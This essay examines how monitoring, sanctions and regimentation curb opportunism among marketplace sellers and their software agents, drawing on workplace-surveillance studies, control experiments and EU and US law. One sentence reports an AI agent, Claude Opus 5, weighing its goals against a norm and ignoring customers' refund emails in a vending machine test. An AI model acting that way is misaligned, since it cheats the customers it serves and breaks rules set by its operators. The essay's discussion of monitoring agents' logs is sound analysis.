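A marketplace could settle disputes over who cracked a cup by requiring buyers to film themselves opening every parcel. The videos would protect honest sellers, but thousands of buyers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, would have to film inside their homes. People who object to this kind of monitoring often say that it reduces their autonomy. In research on multi-agent systems, "autonomy" has two other meanings, and a remedy for opportunism can reduce autonomy in one sense but not in another.

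### Three kinds of autonomy

Engineers call a software agent autonomous when it chooses its own actions instead of following a fixed script. In Luo's model, an agent chooses from the actions it knows it can perform. If some of those actions are forbidden, the agent also has autonomy in a second sense, the freedom to break a norm. A third sense applies to people, who have a claim to run their own lives without somebody watching them.

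| | Agent's capacity to choose actions | Freedom to break a norm | Person's claim to live unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | intact | intact | reduced |
| Disclosure | intact | intact | reduced if the fact is personal |
| Sanctions | intact | intact, but at a price | reduced, because somebody has to detect violations |
| Regimentation | reduced | removed | often intact |

Regimentation restricts the agent more than any other remedy, but it can intrude least on the person. Escrow requires only a delivery scan, whereas fining a seller who takes the money and ships nothing requires the market to investigate. Somebody who dislikes surveillance may therefore prefer escrow on grounds of autonomy, while somebody who wants agents to use their judgement may prefer the fine on the same grounds.

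Research on work is similarly ambiguous. *The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026) reviews studies of software that assigns, monitors and evaluates work. Lu asks which facet of a worker's autonomy the software affects, rather than whether it empowers or controls workers overall.

### Agents that break rules on purpose

Some researchers deliberately build agents that can break norms. Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues argue in *Deliberative Normative Agents* (2000) that norms are useful in a society of agents, but that intelligent violations can be useful too. Their agents represent norms explicitly and take them into account when choosing goals and plans, so an agent can recognise that a norm applies and still decide not to follow it. In some later designs, an agent breaks a norm if it would still benefit overall after the sanction.

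This freedom helps most when norms conflict. Suppose a marketplace fines sellers $5 for shipping late and $50 for shipping a cup that they know is cracked. An hour before the deadline, a seller's agent finds a crack, and a replacement won't arrive until the next day. If the agent is free to miss the deadline, it can ship the replacement a day late and pay $5. If the marketplace has regimented the deadline, so that its software books the courier automatically, the cracked cup ships on time and the seller is fined $50.

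The designers could add an exception, but they would have to foresee every such conflict. They can also learn from violations which norms need changing. If careful agents keep paying the same fine, the rule is probably a bad one. The reason to leave agents this freedom is that it can benefit the people who deal with them, which doesn't assume that a marketplace owes anything to software.

But the same kind of calculation leads to opportunism. Claude Opus 5 made such a calculation before ignoring refund emails in the vending machine test. An agent that weighs a norm against its own goals will break good norms too if its goals are bad enough or the sanctions are too small.

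However, an agent usually loses less by disclosing a justified violation than an opportunistic one. The agent that ships late loses nothing by telling the buyer why, whereas the seller of a cracked cup profits only while the buyer doesn't know about the crack. A marketplace could therefore let agents break certain rules if they immediately tell whoever is affected, and punish unreported violations much more heavily. Reporting is not enough when the victim can do nothing with the information. It is better to block actions that are easy to recognise and almost never justified, such as keeping the payment for an order that never shipped.

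### The argument for monitoring people

The case for monitoring people rests on four premises:

1. Opportunism harms others.
2. Monitoring reduces opportunism.
3. The reduction is worth more than the intrusion.
4. No less intrusive method would work as well.

Harm to the other party is part of the original definition of opportunism, so the first premise is true by definition. But it gives little indication of how much harm a monitor could prevent, because the monitors in Luo's framework don't check for harm. Harm to one party may also benefit others, as when a price cartel collapses.

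Much of the trouble in a market also has nothing to do with opportunism. *Moving opportunism to the back seat* argues that Williamson's theory concentrates on opportunism and largely ignores the costs of bounded rationality, including cognitive biases and differences in how people frame a situation. A buyer and a seller may sincerely disagree about whether a hairline mark in the glaze is a crack. Monitoring for deceit cannot prevent that dispute, so a marketplace that attributes every complaint to opportunism will overestimate the benefits of monitoring.

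### Does monitoring reduce opportunism?

The best field evidence that monitoring works comes from *Cleaning House*, a study of 392 restaurants owned by five firms that adopted software for detecting theft by staff. The firms introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with restaurants that did not yet. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because workers changed their behaviour and not because dishonest ones left. Stealing from an employer is a fairly clear case of opportunism, since the worker knows about the missing money, the employer does not, and the worker gains at the employer's expense.

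An earlier version, *Cleaning House* (2013), cites a field experiment by Nagin and colleagues in which call centre employees committed less fraud after their employer increased audits. A substantial share of the employees did not respond to the change in auditing, which fits Williamson's view that safeguards exist to restrain a minority.

Other research suggests that monitoring can instead increase rule-breaking. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees, in which those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. In a second study, the researchers gave 200 employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and the half who had been told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. The researchers attribute this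 to people feeling less responsible for their conduct when they are monitored, and report that the effect is weaker when people think they are treated fairly.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples. In the 11 samples that measured counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources, monitored employees misbehaved slightly more, with a correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). This correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in such behaviour between people. It is also weak evidence that monitoring causes misbehaviour, because only one of the studies took place in a laboratory, and employers may install monitoring where misconduct is already common.

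That explanation cannot account for the result of Thiel and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers decided whom to monitor. The restaurants may have done better because their software could identify particular thefts, whereas a general announcement of surveillance signals distrust without showing that cheats will be caught. If so, a marketplace has good reason to check specific facts, such as whether a parcel arrived, and little reason to tell its sellers that it is watching everything they do.

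### Ghoshal and Moran's objection

In 1996, the management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran argued that Williamson's theory was dangerous as advice to managers, because acting on it could make it come true. A manager who assumes that employees are opportunistic watches and controls them. The employees take this as distrust, feel less loyal to the organisation and exploit it when they can. The manager then sees more opportunism and tightens control. Ghoshal and Moran also objected to treating organisations as mere substitutes for failed markets. They thought that organisations have advantages of their own, which surveillance would destroy.

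Williamson defended candour in a reply in the same journal. He argued, as he had in earlier work, that people who avoid mentioning a hazard leave themselves exposed to it, when acknowledging it would let them guard against it. He had conceded in 1993 that economists agreed much less about how to describe self-interest than about bounded rationality. Assuming opportunism does not require treating everyone as a suspect. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, he concludes that the wise response to a risk of opportunism is to exchange credible commitments rather than to cheat first.

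This is a good answer to the charge that the theory encourages cynicism. The choice of safeguard also matters, because a warranty is a commitment by the seller that involves no accusation, whereas using a lie detector means treating every seller as a possible liar. But that answer to the charge of cynicism doesn't address Ghoshal and Moran's empirical claim. Williamson's theory takes people's willingness to cheat as given and is about how to organise around it. If safeguards themselves make people more willing to cheat, some will do more harm than good, even when the reasons for them are stated candidly.

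A manager may also find it hard to escape this loop. *Asymmetric Adjustment of Control* (Van Pelt, 2023) uses psychological theory to predict that people who have exercised tight control become more convinced that others are selfish and need controlling. Marketplace operators who monitor everybody also never learn how their sellers would behave unwatched.

### The hidden costs of control

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether control makes people less generous. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice open or impose a minimum. Three groups played with different minimums, and agents gave these amounts on average:

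| Minimum available to the principal | Given when the principal did not impose it | Given when the principal imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 halved the average gift, because it prevented only the smallest gifts and offended people who would have given much more. A minimum of 20 also offended people, but it forced others to give enough extra to make up for this. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. For a market, this suggests that weak controls may be worse than strong ones or none.

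The effect seems to be smaller than this first experiment implied. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) reports four repetitions of the games with the two lower minimums, with 476 people in all. The results largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefits of the minimum. The hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits in a further experiment, in which 228 people made hypothetical decisions for a flat fee. People seem to resent control more when acting on the resentment costs them nothing, so questionnaires about monitoring may overstate how strongly people would react to it.

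None of these games involved monitoring or opportunism, because a minimum that nobody can go below is a form of regimentation, and the agents had no private information to exploit. The experiments support one link in Ghoshal and Moran's loop, that control can reduce goodwill, but they don't show that it leads people to deceive each other, or that the loop keeps going.

How people react to control may also depend on who imposes it. In *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, De Chiara and colleagues found that people in a laboratory reacted more strongly to control by a direct superior than by someone higher up. If this carries over to markets, sellers might resent a rule from a distant platform less than one from a trading partner they know.

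### What monitoring costs the people it watches

Siegel and colleagues found that electronic monitoring at work is associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stress (0.11). The correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01, with a narrow confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.03. Monitoring was unrelated to stress in laboratory studies, but the correlation was 0.16 in field studies, perhaps because a few minutes of monitoring in an experiment matter little to participants. Even small correlations can matter to people who work under monitoring for years.

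A second team, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), found similar results for stress and more encouraging ones for performance. Their paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress, which did not differ significantly with the purpose of the monitoring, and 0.34 with a sense of invaded privacy, though the privacy figure came from only four samples. Task performance was slightly better under monitoring overall (0.11), and more so when the monitoring was for safety or record-keeping (0.20), but it did not improve when employers gave no reason for the monitoring. Ravid's larger 2022 analysis covered more than 23,000 people and found no overall relationship between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

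*Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024) reviews the field and also finds that monitoring has a neutral effect on performance, slightly increases strain and slightly worsens attitudes. König suggests that the average effects may be small because opposing effects cancel out. For example, in a study of truck drivers described in Scientific American, electronically monitored drivers were less likely to exceed their legal hours but more likely to crash.

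Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China twice and found better performance under monitoring, whether its purpose was to develop staff or to prevent misconduct. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, a survey of workers across Europe, links management by software weakly but consistently to health complaints. Monitoring appeared to matter most of the functions it examined. Because both studies are surveys, neither establishes that monitoring caused the better performance or the health complaints.

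These studies are mostly about effort and wellbeing among employees, who spend all day under observation. An occasional seller on a marketplace would presumably suffer less stress, but would also feel less obliged to put up with it. To decide whether monitoring is worthwhile, a marketplace needs to compare the losses it prevents with what the intrusion is worth to the people it watches. If a share *r* of exchanges is opportunistic, each causes a loss *L*, monitoring prevents a share *e* of them, and the intrusion costs people *c* per exchange, then monitoring is worthwhile only if

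*reL* > *c*

In the earlier market, 200 of 10,000 exchanges are opportunistic. If each costs the victim $20 and monitoring prevents half of them, monitoring saves 20 cents per exchange. If people would pay more than that to keep their messages private, the monitoring does more harm than good. The detector also flagged 490 honest exchanges, and if each flag costs an honest seller $3 in time, the saving falls to about 5 cents. If the exchanges were used-car sales and each opportunistic one left the buyer with a $6,000 repair, the saving before false flags would be $60 per exchange, and most people would probably accept quite a lot of monitoring for that.

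Under this calculation, a market may intrude on people's privacy to any degree if buyers gain enough. Anyone who regards privacy as a right will reject the calculation for that reason, and will ask whether the people being monitored agreed to it. The calculation also obscures the fact that nearly all the people who lose privacy are honest.

### What the law allows

Legislators have decided that some intrusions are unacceptable, regardless of the savings. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

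Elsewhere, the Act permits emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. Where other law allows police or migration, asylum and border authorities to use AI "as polygraphs or similar tools", the Act classifies those systems as high-risk too. Systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour are also high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

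Those duties do not apply yet. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later and postpones the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment and law enforcement among these uses. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027; the original was 2 August 2026. The amendment did not lift the prohibition on inferring emotions at work. The duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them has applied since August 2026, with an exception for lawful crime detection.

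How these rules apply to a lie detector is less clear. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but the workplace prohibition mentions only emotions. An employer might argue that software that looks for deceit in a worker's face infers an intention, not an emotion. Software that reads only the text of a seller's messages uses no biometric data, so it falls outside the definition, even though it may be no more accurate. If the seller is an employee, the software may still count as high-risk monitoring of workers.

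The EU's Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, closes part of this gap for people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. It forbids those platforms to use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source of the data. It sets a deadline of 2 December 2026 for member states to put it into national law. It does not cover people who only sell goods online.

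The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that a worker or job applicant take a lie detector test. The Act defines lie detectors to include polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. The Department of Labor's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, so a program that analyses text might also fall outside the Act.

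The main exception lets an employer ask for a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft. The worker must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion and explain it in writing. The employer needs additional evidence to dismiss the worker because of the result or for refusing the test. These limits fit the evidence on the polygraph's accuracy. However, the Act exempts government employers, so it would not have protected the loyal employees in the National Research Council's example.

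Both laws protect people as workers. A marketplace screening independent sellers for dishonesty would face fewer restrictions than a shop screening its own staff, even though losing access to the marketplace could cost a seller their whole income.

### When the monitored agent acts for somebody

Many of these objections seem irrelevant when the seller is a program. Nobody has shown that a selling agent suffers from stress or takes offence at a minimum price. The laws on emotion recognition and polygraphs protect people, and a marketplace that probes a language model's activations is not testing a person.

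An agent that acts for someone holds information about that person. Suppose a buyer tells an agent, "I can pay up to $40, and I need it by Friday for my mother's birthday." The agent's log now contains the buyer's limit, deadline and family circumstances. A monitor that reads the log has access to all of this, whereas the seller sees only an offer of $25. The agent's written reasoning reveals more than its messages, and a probe might detect information the agent never wrote down. Someone who uses a single agent for shopping, email and medical appointments exposes far more through its log than an employee does through a keystroke record.

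The monitor's operator could also exploit what it learns. A marketplace that sells its own cups and reads buyers' logs could raise its price to $40 for this buyer. It would gain at the buyer's expense by using information that the buyer doesn't know the marketplace has, so a monitor meant to prevent opportunism would make a new kind possible.

One solution is to run the monitor on the owner's side and give the marketplace only the verdict. This reveals much less, but sometimes still too much. Suppose a rule forbids agents to misstate their limits, and the buyer's agent says, "I can't go above $30." If the monitor raises an alarm, the marketplace learns that the limit is higher. Sharing only the verdict protects a secret only if nobody can infer the secret from it. Bluffs about limits are usually just hard bargaining, and this leak is another reason not to enforce a rule against them.

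If agents were exempt from monitoring to protect their owners' privacy, a seller who could not get away with lying to a buyer in person could instruct an agent to do it. The owner's privacy is therefore a reason to limit what a monitor collects and who sees it, but not to leave the agent unobserved. Owners also benefit from some monitoring of their own agents, because an agent that deceives suppliers to save money may get its owner banned or sued.

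### Less intrusive designs

Whether a milder method would work as well depends on what the marketplace is trying to prevent. Ravid and colleagues rank the targets of monitoring from most to least invasive, starting with people's thoughts, feelings and physiology, then their bodies and locations, and then how they perform a task. A lie detector would rank among the most invasive methods, while checking whether a cup arrived in good condition would rank with monitoring task performance or lower.

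Monitoring only outcomes is therefore the obvious place to start. The marketplace compares what the buyer ordered with what arrived, without reading anybody's messages. This doesn't distinguish a cheat from a careless packer, but the buyer deserves a refund in either case. Knowledge and intention matter only when the marketplace wants to punish someone. For cheap goods with visible defects, inspections, warranties and outcome checks probably prevent most of the harm, and closer monitoring is not the only effective remedy. It is more plausibly the only one for services such as car repair, where the customer may never find out that an expensive repair was unnecessary.

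Random audits reduce the number of people under observation but need larger penalties. Suppose a seller can gain $20 by cheating, and an audit catches 90% of cheats and wrongly convicts 5% of honest sellers. If the marketplace audits every sale, the fine must exceed 20/(0.9 − 0.05), or about $23.50, to deter cheating. If it audits one sale in ten, the fine must exceed about $235. An honest seller expects to lose about $1.18 per sale either way. But in 10,000 honest sales, auditing everything produces 500 wrongful fines of $23.50, while random audits produce 50 of $235. Nine sales in ten stay private, but each wrongly fined seller loses ten times as much. Random audits therefore need a better appeals process than universal monitoring does.

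Monitoring can deter people only if they know about it, and Ravid and colleagues found that people have more positive attitudes to monitoring that is transparent and less invasive. But telling people they are monitored does not seem to remove the stress, and constant reminders may add to it. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, job satisfaction had a correlation of −0.31 with monitoring that gave employees feedback and −0.10 with monitoring that did not, although the first figure comes from only two samples.

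The explanation people receive may matter as much as the monitoring itself. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Top performers' productivity dropped by nearly 20% when they could turn off monitoring software but weren't told why, and did not drop when they were told they had earned this through their impressive output. A marketplace could try the same with sellers who have a long record of undamaged deliveries, though it would still need occasional audits to catch those who built up a good record to exploit it.

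Consent is weaker than notice in practice, because a seller whose customers are all on one marketplace will agree to any rules it sets. Consent is more meaningful when sellers can move to another marketplace, or when the marketplace offers them a real alternative, such as paying a deposit on each sale instead of letting it scan their messages.

*How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (FAU, 2025), a study of 886 people, reports that employees found monitoring more invasive and less acceptable when managers could see the data. Participants were responding to imagined scenarios, which may overstate how people would behave, but restricting access takes little effort. A marketplace could keep its monitoring records from the staff who set prices or choose which products to promote.

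Human review protects people from a detector's mistakes, but it also intrudes on their privacy. When 73% of flags are wrong, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who opens every flagged conversation reads the private messages of 490 honest pairs of traders. Most people would rather have a program scan their messages than a stranger read them. The reviewer should therefore start with the evidence that reveals least, such as a photograph of the cup, and open the messages only if that doesn't settle the matter. The reviewer also needs evidence that the detector didn't have.

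An appeal lets the accused supply that evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account, and all but the smallest must offer a free complaints process that isn't decided by software alone. Appeals cannot fully make up for a poor detector, because many wrongly accused sellers won't file one. Someone who sells three cups a year will probably accept a $20 fine and leave. A low rate of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that a monitor is accurate, and a marketplace that wants to know its error rate should investigate a random sample of its penalties, including those nobody contested.
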